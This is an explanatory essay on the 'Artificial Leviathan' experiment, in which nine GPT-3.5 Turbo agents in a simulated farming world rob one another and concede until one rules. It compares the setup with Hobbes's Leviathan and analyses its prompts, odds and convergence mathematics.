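# Rulers and Social Contracts among Language-Model Agents in a Hobbesian State of Nature

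## Hobbes's argument and the agents used to test it

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed nine language-model agents in a small simulated world of food and farmland and left them to fend for themselves. The agents began by robbing one another. After a while some gave in to their robbers and became their subordinates, and eventually all of them were under a single ruler. This happened in all four runs. The researchers compare it to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's account in *Leviathan* (1651), in which people without a government live in a state of war and escape it by submitting to a sovereign.

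Each character was a language-model agent, a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) chooses each action, given a description of its situation and its memory. Nobody scripted the individual robberies or surrenders. But the researchers wrote the rules of the world and the descriptions of the agents' characters, so judging the result takes a fair understanding of both what Hobbes argued and what kind of agents were used to test it.

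### Why Hobbes expected war

Hobbes lived through the political collapse that ended in the English Civil War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he sought principles for building a state that would not destroy itself from within. He started by imagining life without government. In this state of nature there is no common power, meaning that nobody has both the recognised authority to settle disputes and the strength to enforce a settlement.

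Hobbes did not think that all of humanity had once lived in a state of nature. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he writes that it "was never generally so, over all the world". He offers civil wars, the standing hostility between kings with their forts and spies, and what he believed about the peoples of America as approximations. He infers the state of nature from what people are like. He asks readers who doubt him to notice that they lock their chests even in their own houses, though they know there are laws and armed officers.

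Hobbes's first premise is that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, and everyone gains about the same amount of experience in the same time. So strength alone keeps nobody safe, and nobody has reason to give up hope of getting what he wants. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

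From here Hobbes derives three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, by which he means distrust, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" or any other sign that someone undervalues them.

Diffidence matters most to the argument because it leads even people who want neither loot nor fame to fight. A farmer may be content with his own field, but he knows that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and he cannot tell whether his neighbour is one of them. If he does nothing while such a neighbour gathers land and followers, he will face a stronger enemy later. Hobbes says the reasonable course is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until no one else is strong enough to threaten him. Even a peaceful neighbour can reason the same way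 about the farmer.

Hobbes calls the result a war of every man against every man. His definition of war includes all the time in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. A week without fighting in the state of nature therefore still counts as war, and the damage comes from the uncertainty as much as from the violence. Nobody farms or builds if he cannot count on keeping what he makes. There is also no property or injustice, because there is no law to define them. Hobbes calls human life in this condition "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

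Scholars still disagree about what causes conflict in Hobbes's state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three readings. People may be shortsighted and put present wants ahead of their long-term interest. They may be fully rational but caught in something like the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Or passions such as pride and envy, perhaps in only a few people, may overrule calmer judgment. Anyone who builds a simulated state of nature has to choose among these readings, knowingly or not, because proud agents and frightened ones need different descriptions.

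### Covenants and the two routes to a sovereign

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explains why people can't end the fighting just by promising to stop. In the state of nature, each person may do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive. Almost anything might be necessary, so each has in effect a right to everything, including other people's bodies. Hobbes derives two laws from reason. The first is to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to lay down the right to everything, provided that others do the same, because a man who disarms alone makes himself prey.

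Hobbes defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights. It becomes a covenant when at least one side is to perform later and the other has to trust it in the meantime. Suppose two neighbours agree to hand over their weapons, one today and the other tomorrow. Whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, because, Hobbes writes, "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition, avarice, anger". In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion that arises after the agreement therefore makes such a covenant void. If there is a power over both neighbours that can punish whoever breaks the agreement, the suspicion is no longer reasonable, and the one who agreed to go first has to do so.

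Some promises bind without a government. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom in return for his life has already received his side of the bargain, and Hobbes holds that he must pay, even though he promised out of fear. In chapter 15, Hobbes also answers a "fool" who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. He limits his reply to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can compel performance. He argues that nobody survives a war of all against all without confederates, and that a man who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can stay in their company only if they misjudge him, which he cannot sensibly rely on for his survival. The reply is strongest where people notice and remember cheating, and much weaker against a cheat whom nobody catches.

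So Hobbes thinks prudence supports some cooperation before there is a state, but not enough. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he considers less demanding alternatives to a state. A small band gives little security, because a few extra men can give the other side victory. In a large crowd, people who each follow their own judgment get in one another's way. An alliance for a single war falls apart when the enemy is gone. Bees and ants live together without a ruler, but they do not compete for honour, and what is good for each of them is good for all.

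In Hobbes's solution, everyone confers "all their power and strength upon one man, or upon one assembly". Each person covenants with every other to give up the right of governing himself, on condition that the other does the same, and to regard whatever the ruler does for the common peace as his own act. The people united in this way are a commonwealth. The person or assembly they obey is the sovereign, and everyone else is a subject. The war ends because the sovereign can force people to keep their promises.

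People have to make the covenant that sets up the enforcer before any enforcer exists, so by the reasoning of chapter 14 it looks as fragile as any other promise. Once enough people obey, the sovereign is strong enough to compel the rest, but some people have to obey before then. The problem is smaller if the future ruler is already stronger than the others, which is how one of Hobbes's two routes to sovereignty begins.

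In a commonwealth by institution, fear of one another leads people to covenant among themselves to obey the same ruler. They agree to accept whichever person or assembly the majority chooses, and according to chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, the agreement binds those who voted against the choice as firmly as those who voted for it. The sovereign makes no covenant with the subjects and so cannot break one.

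In a commonwealth by acquisition, the defeated or threatened promise to obey the one they fear. Hobbes insists in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, that the right to rule comes from this promise rather than from victory. A captive in chains has promised nothing and may justly escape or kill his captor, but one who has promised service and is then trusted with his liberty owes obedience. Hobbes argues that fear does not void the promise, because fear motivates both ways of founding a commonwealth, and if it voided covenants, no subject would have to obey. The sovereign has the same rights either way, and subjects have the same duty to obey, though they need not, for example, let themselves be killed without resisting.

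Dai and colleagues apply this vocabulary to events in a program. They define the state of nature as the opening phase, before any agent has submitted to another, and the commonwealth as the situation in which all the others are subordinate to one agent. The transition happens through concession, in which a robbed agent yields and becomes the robber's permanent subordinate. An agent with no superior is independent, even if it has subordinates, and convergence is the moment when only one independent agent is left. They compare behaviour before and after convergence, so in those comparisons the state of nature includes the transition.

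### How a language-model agent reaches a decision

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. It draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model alone does not act or remember past events, so programmers make an agent by wrapping the model in a larger program that describes a situation to it and carries out its answers. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its program stored each character's experiences in a "memory stream" and fed the important ones back to the model, which wrote a plan for the next day.

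*From Language to Action* (2025), a review of language-model agents, lists four parts that they usually have: profile, memory, planning and action. The result of each action feeds back into memory. The agents in the Hobbes experiment are fairly simple. They have no separate planning stage, so the model reads its situation and then directly names an action.

Before each decision, the model receives a prompt that describes the world, the agent's traits and the allowed actions. This is its only information about its situation. The traits make up the agent's profile. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the profile as giving an agent a stable character, so that an agent whose profile stresses security will tend to choose safer plans. The profile matters here because the same model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, plays all nine agents, which differ only in their prompts.

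The model retains nothing between requests, so the program includes a log of the agent's past events in each prompt as its memory. Memory depth is the number of most recent events in the log, normally 30. After three days, one agent's entire log consisted of a rejected offer of 2 units of land for 4 of food, a failed attempt to rob agent 4 that lowered the robber's social position by one unit, and a day's farming that produced about 2.8 units of food.

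An agent can only farm, trade, rob or donate, and when another agent robs it, it can only resist or concede. A fixed list of actions works in narrow settings but limits what agents can plan in open-ended ones (*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, 2026). This list has no option for joining forces against a strong neighbour, although Hobbes based his claim of equality partly on the ability of the weak to do so.

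The last ingredient is a sampling setting called top-p, which controls how far the model may stray from its most probable answers. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) has the exact definition. Sort the tokens by probability, so that P(v₁) ≥ P(v₂) ≥ …, and find the smallest m for which

P(v₁) + P(v₂) + … + P(vₘ) ≥ p.

The model then rescales the probabilities of those m tokens to add up to 1 and draws only from them. Fewer tokens are kept when the probability is concentrated on a few. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the token "4" has 99% of the probability after "2 + 2 =", so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only that token, while the same setting might keep more than fifty candidates after "I enjoy eating".

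Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robbed agent's model gives "resist" a probability of 0.7 and "concede" 0.3, and that each is one token. At a top-p of 0.9 both options remain, and the agent concedes three times in ten. At 0.5 only "resist" remains, and the agent never concedes. Dai and colleagues set top-p to 1 by default, which excludes no tokens. In other runs they vary top-p to represent reason and memory depth to represent memory, the two faculties they see as central to Hobbes's passage from chaos to order. Memory depth is a natural match, but top-p is a looser one, since a low setting makes an agent predictable whether or not its most likely answer is sensible.

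The paper prints one proposed trade in full, which shows how the parts work together. On agent 0's turn, the program fills in a template with the agent's name, its scores for traits such as aggressiveness and strength, everyone's holdings of land and food, the agent's log, and a long description of the world that includes the sentence "You are self-centered." It adds a second block of text with the announcement of a new day and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with a short structured record offering to give agent 1 one unit of land for one unit of food, with the reason that it wants to increase its food supply. The program then asks the model, now acting as agent 1, whether to accept the offer, and it rejects it. Finally, the program has the model write a description of the event and adds it to both agents' logs, where it can affect what they do next.

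The stated reason calls for some caution because it is more text from the same model. Dai and colleagues regard the steps from prompt to choice as largely opaque, so an observer can check only the prompt and the resulting action.

Whether the history of nine such agents can be read as Hobbes's story depends on how much the agents chose themselves, how closely their path follows the one in *Leviathan*, and how much the wording of the prompts, the length of the memory and the choice of model affected the outcome. The model chose each robbery and each surrender, but the program made every surrender permanent, and the prompts described the agents as selfish and hungry for glory from the start. Dai and colleagues call the path Hobbesian in structure only, because they did not build in a full psychology of fear of death, long-term deliberation and moral obligation. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several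 generations older than the models of 2026, and a different model given the same prompt might resist where this one conceded.

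## How the Artificial Leviathan experiment works

Each run starts with nine agents, each with 10 units of land and 2 units of food. Every day, an agent eats 1 unit of food and takes one action. It sees its 30 most recent events when it chooses that action. Agents can communicate only by making or answering trade offers. The program records each agent's holdings and rank, and who has submitted to whom.

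### A day in the world

Agents take turns. On its turn, an agent first responds to any robbery or trade offer aimed at it, then takes an action of its own. Responding does not use up its action for the day, so an agent robbed by three others can fight all three and still farm. The day ends once every agent has acted and no robbery or offer is waiting for a response.

Farming produces food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, an agent with 10 units of land harvests 5 units of food on average, five times what it eats in a day. It would harvest less than its daily ration on only one farming day in ten. So food is not scarce at the start, and nine agents that only farmed would soon have a surplus.

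Land is valuable in this world because each unit adds half a unit of food to an average day's farming. In the trade described earlier, agent 0 offered agent 1 one unit of land for one unit of food. The land would have produced that much food in about two days of farming, but agent 1 turned the offer down, apparently without calculating this. The agent whose log appeared earlier also seems not to have done the arithmetic when, on the first day, it offered 2 units of land for 4 of food to a partner that had started with only 2 units of food.

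To trade, an agent names a partner, what it will give and what it wants in return. The partner accepts or rejects the offer. The program carries out accepted trades, so neither side can take the other's goods without handing over its own. Dai and colleagues include trade to represent cooperation, which they believe early humans needed to survive. Agents can also donate food or land, getting nothing in return. The researchers did not expect self-centred agents to donate, and none did in any run. They take this as a sign that the description of the agents' character worked.

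The remaining action is robbery. The robber picks a target and tries to take its food or land, and the target either resists or concedes. If it resists, the program decides the fight at random, with odds that depend on the two agents' strength. A successful robber gets the goods and rises in social position, while one that fails gets nothing and drops one unit in social position.

### Traits and the odds in a fight

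Before a run begins, the program gives each agent traits that stay fixed throughout. In the baseline runs, it draws them from normal distributions (bell curves, with most values near the average) because Dai and colleagues wanted the group to resemble a human population. The prompt also includes the agent's social position, land and food, which change from day to day.

| Quantity | Values | Where it has an effect |
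|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | −1 to 1 | Only in the prompt, as a tendency to rob |
| Covetousness | 1.1 to 1.6 | Only in the prompt, as a wish for more than the agent needs |
| Strength | Standard deviation of 0.2 | In the prompt and in the odds of a fight |
| Desire for glory, desire for peace | One number each | Only in the prompt that a robbed agent receives |
| Social position | Depends on land, food and battles won | In the prompt, as something to pursue |

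Strength is the only trait that the program uses in a calculation. The others affect an agent's behavior only through how the model interprets them, and it is hard to know how differently GPT-3.5 Turbo interprets an aggressiveness of 0.3 and one of 0.5. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to quantify a trait, because language models have no built-in psychology to attach such numbers to. They call their method an experimental probe rather than a rigorous test of psychological theory.

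The chance that agent A beats agent B is the sigmoid of the difference in their strength. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B)).

When two agents are equally strong, each wins half of their fights. When strength has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference in strength between two randomly chosen agents has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. In a typical pair, with a difference of 0.28, the stronger agent wins only 1 / (1 + e^−0.28) ≈ 57% of the fights. The strongest of nine agents is on average about 0.59 above the weakest and would beat it only 64% of the time.

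Either agent in a fight therefore has a nearly even chance of winning. This fits Hobbes's premise of rough equality, but it results from the scale the researchers chose. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 0.2, the stronger agent in a typical pair would win about 94% of fights.

It also means that an agent learns little from losing. The prompt gives an agent its own strength and everyone's land and food, but not its rivals' strength, so the agent has to judge its chances from past fights. In a typical pair, the weaker agent loses three fights in a row about 18% of the time, and the stronger one about 8%. So an agent that gives up after three straight defeats is quite often yielding to a weaker rival.

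### What the prompts contain

Dai and colleagues begin every request to the model with the same general description of the world, which gives the agents two kinds of pleasure to pursue. Sensual pleasure comes from eating. Pleasure of the mind comes from reflecting on one's ability to secure future goods, which the prompt equates mainly with social position and calls glory. Each agent is "self-centered" and puts its own pleasures and rank first, even when this harms the others.

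The prompt also ranks the agent's motives. Self-preservation comes before getting food, but "glory is more important than self-preservation", and the agent would rather die than "suffer slander". In all other circumstances, the agent strongly desires to live peacefully and avoid a violent death. An agent that follows this ranking literally has a reason to resist a robbery even when resisting is dangerous.

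The prompt includes a rule for hungry agents: "If food is less than 1, your next action will be to rob food." It also includes the claim that a hungry agent must rob to survive. This claim is false in the simulation, where agents can always choose to farm and the starting plot yields 5 units of food on an average day. But the prompt is the model's only source of information about the simulated world, so a hungry agent has good reason to believe the claim.

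The agents' distrust also comes from the prompt. Each agent reads that it has limited knowledge of the others and is suspicious of them, and that a trading partner may take its goods without paying, although the program makes cheating in a trade impossible. It also reads that it would like to communicate with the others but fears they might take it for a robber and fight. It has no action for communicating. Hobbes derives distrust from people's situation, but these agents are suspicious before the first day, and they could not have learned this from being cheated in a trade.

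When an agent is choosing its action for the day, it also receives a second block of text, which introduces the four actions and adds, "You're not restrained by any ethical considerations." According to this text, farming brings food but does nothing for social position, while a successful robbery often brings more food and a higher position. This conflicts with the general description, which lists food among the things that determine social position, so a good harvest should raise an agent's rank. The second block also encourages agents to try actions they have seldom used, which gives even agents satisfied with farming some reason to rob occasionally.

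The model also reads in its instructions that an agent does not know the consequence of an action unless that consequence is in its memory. Dai and colleagues use robbery as the example. If robbing has proved better than farming after ten days, the agent will be more inclined to rob on the eleventh. An example in which farming proved better would have worked just as well.

A robbed agent receives the general description and a different second block, which presents the choice as a comparison of utilities, or each option's value to the agent. The utility of fighting back combines the agent's desire for glory with its chance of winning, and the utility of conceding is its desire for peace. Dai and colleagues give the model numbers for the two desires but no formula, so it weighs the options itself. Since both numbers stay fixed, only the agent's estimate of its chance of winning can change from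 one robbery to the next.

The same block limits when the agent may surrender based on that estimate. It includes the line "If you've never lost to this agent before, then you wouldn't want to concede" and treats resistance as the right option unless the agent has "lost many times to this agent". Losses to other robbers do not count. The model decides how many losses count as "many" and must answer with a single word, "concede" or "resist".

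### What concession commits an agent to

Dai and colleagues describe concession as a contract. The robbed agent lets the robber take its food or land at will, and in return the robber is expected to protect it from other robbers. The researchers think the arrangement could benefit both sides. Because it is permanent, they wanted agents to concede only when sure that they would rarely win.

After an agent concedes, its prompt includes an added instruction to accept whatever its superior does, even if the superior takes everything. The agent has "no right to resist or refuse". When the superior robs a subordinate, the program transfers the goods without asking the subordinate for a response, and the robbery does not raise the superior's social position. The subordinate can no longer act against anyone outside its group, which consists of the superior and everyone else who has conceded to that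 superior. It can still farm, trade and rob its fellow subordinates.

The printed prompt contains a contradiction that anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to resolve. It bars a subordinate from initiating any action against its superior, but a few lines later it includes the superior among the agents the subordinate may target. This probably means that a subordinate may trade with its superior or give it a gift but may not rob it.

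A superior's duties are vaguer than a subordinate's. Under its prompt, a superior must defend its subordinates, because their property now belongs to it, and may punish anyone who robs them. The list of actions doesn't include punishment, so the closest a superior can come is to rob the offender. Subordinates may also need little defense, because the prompt for independent agents permits them to rob only agents who are not subordinates. If the program enforces that limit, a subordinate is safe from outsiders even if its superior does nothing.

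If a superior is robbed and concedes, the winner becomes the superior of the whole group. The old superior loses all authority over its former subordinates and joins them under the new superior, and the subordinates have no say in the change. Every subordinate answers directly to a single independent agent, so there are no intermediate ranks. Each concession by an independent agent reduces the number of independent agents by one, so nine become one after eight such concessions.

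Followers do not help their superior in a fight. The odds depend on the two fighters' strength, which never changes, so an agent with seven subordinates is no harder to beat than it was alone. In Hobbes's argument, a neighbour who gathers land and followers is dangerous because he grows stronger. In the experiment, gathering them gives an agent more to lose without making it stronger. A lone agent of average strength has a fair chance against the superior in every fight, and if the lone agent wins often enough, the superior may concede and bring all seven subordinates along.

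An agent conceding for the first time agrees to terms it has mostly not read, which is odd for a contract. A robbed agent learns from its prompt that conceding will make it the robber's subordinate, but not what a subordinate gives up or gets. The general description includes a passing remark that a superior punishes cheats in trade, but the agent reads about the promise of protection and the loss of the right to refuse only after it has conceded. The prompt as printed also omits that the arrangement is permanent, although Dai and colleagues report that they warned agents about this.

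### One robbery, from attempt to contract

A screenshot of the program's interface shows agent 1 planning to rob agent 3. Its stated aim is to gain more land and, through land, a higher social position. The example below continues this robbery under the rules above, using invented numbers.

Agent 1 has nothing to answer that day, so the program sends the model the general description with agent 1's details, followed by the block listing the four actions. The model replies with a short record, with robbery as the action and agent 3 as the target. This uses agent 1's action for the day, and the robbery is pending until agent 3 answers it.

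On agent 3's turn, the program checks whether agent 1 is its superior. Agent 1 is not, so agent 3 can resist or concede. The model receives agent 3's details and the block about glory and peace. The log contains no defeat by agent 1, and the block discourages conceding to a robber who has never won. The model outputs the choice to resist.

Suppose agent 1 is 0.28 stronger. Its chance of winning is 57%, so the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and agent 1 wins if the number is below 0.57. The program draws 0.41, so agent 1 takes the land and rises in social position. The program records the fight in both agents' logs. Agent 3 still has its action for the day and farms what is left of its land.

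Agent 1's log now contains a successful robbery, and its prompt encourages it to repeat what has worked. It robs agent 3 again on two later days, and agent 3 resists and loses both times. By the fourth attempt, agent 3's log contains three defeats by agent 1. The model may or may not treat three defeats as many. If agent 3 concedes, agent 1 takes what it came for without a fight, and the program records agent 1 as agent 3's superior.

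Both agents' prompts then change. Agent 3 reads that it has conceded, whom it must obey, and who else belongs to the group. Agent 1 reads that agent 3 is its subordinate and that it effectively controls all of agent 3's property. If agents 5 and 8 had conceded to agent 3 earlier, they would now belong to agent 1 as well, even though neither had fought it.

Once a defeat drops off the end of the log, the agent has no record of it, so the losses have to come close enough together for several to be in the log at once.

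### The benchmarks and the reasons for the design

To decide whether a run has followed Hobbes's path, Dai and colleagues set three benchmarks:

1. The agents begin in a state of nature, with many conflicts and much distrust.
2. They are able to form contracts and move to a commonwealth.
3. Under the commonwealth they have considerably more peaceful interactions and less violence than before.

They check the second by looking for convergence and the other two by counting actions. The total includes robberies, trades and farming days, but not donations, since there were none. The robbery rate is the number of robberies divided by this total. The violence rate is meant to be the number of resisted robberies divided by the same total, though the 2024 version's table of formulas has "resisted trade" instead, evidently by mistake. They count a fall in the robbery rate together with a rise in farming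 and trade as a more peaceful society. They don't measure distrust separately, although the share of trade offers that agents accept gives some idea of it.

All four baseline runs met all three benchmarks. Dai and colleagues take such a result to suggest that the agents behave in ways reminiscent of humans, at least within the framework of social contract theory. The first benchmark in particular may not support that conclusion, because agents would meet it whether they had reasoned their way into conflict or merely did what a prompt full of glory, suspicion and robbery led them to do.

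Practical limits kept the simulation small. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts only a limited amount of text per request, and every request has to include the agent's log, so the researchers did not extend the memory much beyond 30 events. Some runs exceeded the text limit and stopped early. The researchers considered GPT-4, a more capable model, but found it too slow for long runs. A large population was not feasible even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they used nine agents, which they concede falls well short of a functioning community of even moderate complexity.

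Artificial Leviathan repeated the baseline four times to rule out chance and ran each changed setting three times. The repetitions used the same prompts and the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they can't show whether the results depend on the prompts' wording or on that model.

### Two versions and a retired model

Dai and colleagues presented the paper in 2024 at a workshop on AI and behavioural science at ACM SIGKDD, a data-mining conference. They last revised it in October 2026. The rules and the main result are the same in both versions, but the description of one setting has changed, which affects how to interpret the results.

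In the 2024 version, each agent had a trait called "intelligence". The researchers reasoned that a model's most probable answer is often its most intelligent one, so they represented intelligence by how closely an agent kept to its probable answers. They controlled this in some runs with top-p and in others with temperature, which makes less likely answers more or less probable without excluding any. The current version calls the trait "behavioral predictability", which fits what the setting does. It also omits a passage from the 2024 conclusion that presented intelligence as a key component of the simulation.

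The revision makes the work easier to check. In 2024 Dai and colleagues said only that they had slightly modified the prompts for superiors and subordinates. They now print both prompts in full, and most of what is known about the terms of a concession comes from them. They have also added charts for each setting they varied and a reply to four dangers of social simulation that Eckhart Arnold described in 2014. In the reply, they explain that they want their assumptions to be open to inspection and criticism. The printed prompts still lack part of the required output format, and the data are available only on request.

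The revised paper still describes GPT-4 as too slow for long experiments, and its authors do not expect such limits to disappear soon. This was out of date by the end of October 2026. In April, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4 on 23 October, and suggested GPT-5.6 Terra as the substitute for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A later OpenAI list no longer includes GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models awaiting retirement, and it defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard service.

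Some developers may be able to arrange special access to a retired model, but anyone else who rebuilds the experiment will have to run the prompts on a different one. They could then probably use a longer log and more than nine agents. If those agents refused to concede, however, they would need further runs to tell whether the new model or the larger world caused it.

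## What the agents did and how much of it the rules guarantee

All four baseline runs ended with eight agents subordinate to the ninth. Dai and colleagues plot one of these runs day by day. In its early days, more than 60% of actions were robberies and around 30% were farming and trade (presumably combined, since the shares must add up to 100%). As agents conceded to one another, robbery declined and farming rose. By day 21 only one independent agent was left, and robbery kept falling afterwards. The researchers describe the change as a shift towards prioritising safety and security.

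In the 2024 version of the paper, the comparison of behaviour before and after convergence came from a single run. The revised version gives averages over 85 runs:

| Share of all actions | Before one ruler | Under one ruler | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.391 ± 0.066 | 0.037 ± 0.014 | −90.5% |
| Resisted robbery (violence) | 0.312 ± 0.067 | 0.010 ± 0.011 | −96.8% |
| Farming | 0.477 ± 0.060 | 0.737 ± 0.037 | +54.5% |
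| Trade offers | 0.132 ± 0.029 | 0.228 ± 0.034 | +72.7% |
| Accepted trades | 0.044 ± 0.017 | 0.068 ± 0.020 | +54.5% |

None of the agents donated. The nine agents take a total of nine actions a day, so a robbery rate of 0.391 means about three and a half robberies a day, and a rate of 0.037 means one every three days.

Dai and colleagues do not define the ± values, but they are probably standard deviations or margins of a confidence interval. They can't be standard errors, because with 85 runs a standard error of 0.066 would require a standard deviation of 0.066 × √85 ≈ 0.61 between runs, and the standard deviation of a share between 0 and 1 can hardly exceed 0.5. In either case, the fall in robbery, 0.354, is more than five times the larger of the two ± values beside it, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

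Surprisingly, farming was already more common than robbery before convergence, 0.477 to 0.391 in the table, when the agents were supposedly in a state of nature. But "before" covers everything up to the last concession, including days when most of the agents had already submitted to someone. This may explain why the table differs from the start of the plotted run, where robbery is above 0.6.

A rough calculation can reconcile the two. Suppose the eight concessions are evenly spaced. Then on average 3.5 of the nine agents are subordinates during this phase, and they take 39% of the actions. If subordinates rob at the later rate of 0.037, the robbery rate r of the independent agents has to satisfy

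0.61 × r + 0.39 × 0.037 = 0.391,

which gives r ≈ 0.62. This is close to where the plotted run begins. The match may be luck, because it sets an average over many runs beside a single one. If it isn't, robbery fell one concession at a time, as each agent became a subordinate, and the moment when the last rival gave in made little difference.

### Which runs the averages combine

Dai and colleagues do not list the 85 runs, but they did only four baseline runs, so at least 81 of the 85 used altered settings. If all four are among the 85, the other 81 would fit 27 altered settings at the usual three runs each. They varied the agents' traits, the prompts, memory depth, top-p and the number of agents.

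So the table probably mixes groups of five, nine and fifteen agents, some of which could remember only the previous day. A fall in robbery that appears across such a mixture does not depend on one lucky choice of settings. But readers can't get the baseline rates from the table, and anyone who takes the 85 runs for repetitions of the same experiment will think the baseline is much better tested than it is.

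Runs that never converged are a bigger problem, because a society that never comes under one ruler has no "after" to measure. Low top-p settings delayed or prevented convergence, and some runs stopped early because the prompt had become too long. Either those runs are missing from the 85, or they contribute only to the "before" column. One of the paper's correlations with convergence time uses 83 runs, which may mean that two of the 85 had no convergence time.

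Leaving such runs out would hardly change the "before" column. If three excluded runs had consisted entirely of robbery and resistance, which is how agents behaved at a top-p of 0.5, including them would raise the average robbery rate before convergence from 0.391 to 0.412. The "under one ruler" column would be the same even if half of all societies had gone on fighting forever. The table therefore shows what happens in societies that reach a single ruler, not how often they reach one. For the baseline, the evidence on how often comes from the four runs.

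### Why nine independent agents become one

The rules make concessions permanent, so the four-out-of-four result is much weaker evidence that language-model agents tend towards a single ruler than it may sound.

The number of independent agents, K, starts at 9. When one independent agent concedes to another, their groups merge and K falls by one. Under the rules, K can never rise, because subordinates cannot leave their superior, and they move with it if it concedes to someone else. K can stay the same for a long time, and once it reaches 1 it no longer changes.

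Now suppose that as long as K is above 1, the chance of a merger on any given day never drops below some positive number ε, whatever has happened so far. The chance of going n days without a merger is then at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Each of the eight mergers will therefore happen sooner or later with probability 1, and the society will end up under one ruler. The floor can be very low. If ε is 0.01, convergence takes at most 800 days on average, but it is still certain.

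We can estimate a realistic time scale by assuming that at most one merger happens each day, with constant probability p. The average wait for a merger is 1/p days, so eight mergers take 8/p days on average. With p = 0.38, that is 21 days, the length of the plotted run. The standard deviation is √(8 × 0.62)/0.38, or about 6 days, so identical societies would often converge as early as day 15 or as late as day 27.

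Agents don't need a language model for this. Imagine agents that choose among the four actions at random, with equal probability, and toss a coin when robbed to decide whether to concede. Independent agents rob only one another. With K of them, there are on average K/4 such robberies a day and K/8 mergers, so it takes about 8/K days to lose the next independent agent. The whole process takes about

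8 × (1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2) ≈ 15 days.

These agents have no fear, memory or wish for safety, and they would come under a single ruler about a week sooner than the agents in the plotted run did.

Without permanence, the society would not stay under one ruler. Suppose each subordinate had a 5% chance of breaking away on any day. The chance that all eight stayed for one more day would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and a society under one ruler would lose its first member after about three days on average. Mergers might reunite it, but only until the next departure.

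Four runs are also a small sample. Even if only half of all baseline runs converged, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four did.

### Which robberies one ruler leaves possible

The rules nearly guarantee a single ruler. Whether they also guarantee peace depends on who may still rob whom, and the prompts are unclear about this.

Nine independent agents make 9 × 8 = 72 possible pairs of robber and target. When one agent rules the other eight, the ruler robs a subordinate in 8 of these pairs, a subordinate robs another subordinate in 56, and a subordinate robs the ruler in 8.

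The ruler may rob its subordinates, who cannot resist.

The prompts conflict over whether a subordinate may rob the ruler. A subordinate's instructions forbid it, though not quite consistently. A line in the general description of the world permits an agent to rob superiors. That line mentions "independent individuals like you", so perhaps the program shows it only to independent agents. If subordinates see it too, their prompt both permits and forbids robbing the ruler.

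A successful revolt would not undo the convergence result, whichever instruction applies. If the ruler conceded to a subordinate, the two would change places, and there would still be exactly one independent agent.

The line about robbing superiors matters more for robbery among subordinates. It permits an agent to rob those who are "not subordinates in commonwealth", so an agent that reads it as a rule may not rob fellow subordinates. The instructions after concession, however, let a subordinate direct its actions at anyone in its group and do not exclude robbery.

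On a narrow interpretation, only the ruler can rob, and the rules guarantee peace. The ruler takes one action in nine, so the robbery rate could not exceed 0.111 even if the ruler robbed someone every day. Violence would be zero because nobody may resist the ruler. On a broad interpretation, at least 64 of the 72 combinations remain possible, and the agents robbed less because the model chose other actions.

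The measured violence rate of 0.010 favours the broad interpretation, at least for the program itself. The ruler's targets cannot resist, so subordinates must have started the fights that took place, and the program apparently let them. But the rate is very low, and some runs may have had no such fights. The prompt may still have discouraged most subordinates from starting fights.

The rates also limit how often each kind of agent could have robbed. Unresisted robberies made up 0.037 − 0.010 = 0.027 of actions under one ruler. Even if the ruler committed all of these, in a group of nine it robbed on at most about 24% of its turns. Subordinates robbed on between 1% and 4% of their turns and, by the earlier estimate, independent agents robbed on about 62%.

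This drop is much more interesting than the emergence of a single ruler, because the agents that choose at random would also end up under one ruler, but on the broad interpretation they would keep robbing on a quarter of their turns. Something made GPT-3.5 Turbo behave differently once it was writing for a subordinate.

The most obvious possible explanation for why agents rob less after conceding is that the text they receive changes. Before conceding, an agent reads that it knows little about the others and is suspicious of them. Afterwards it reads that it is familiar with everyone in its group, that its superior protects its land and that the superior will punish anyone in the group who cheats in a trade. The new wording alone might lead a model that follows its prompts to stop robbing, even if it had learned nothing from the fighting. An experimenter could test this by keeping the rules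 of concession and leaving the old description of distrust in place. If robbery still fell, the new wording would not be the cause.

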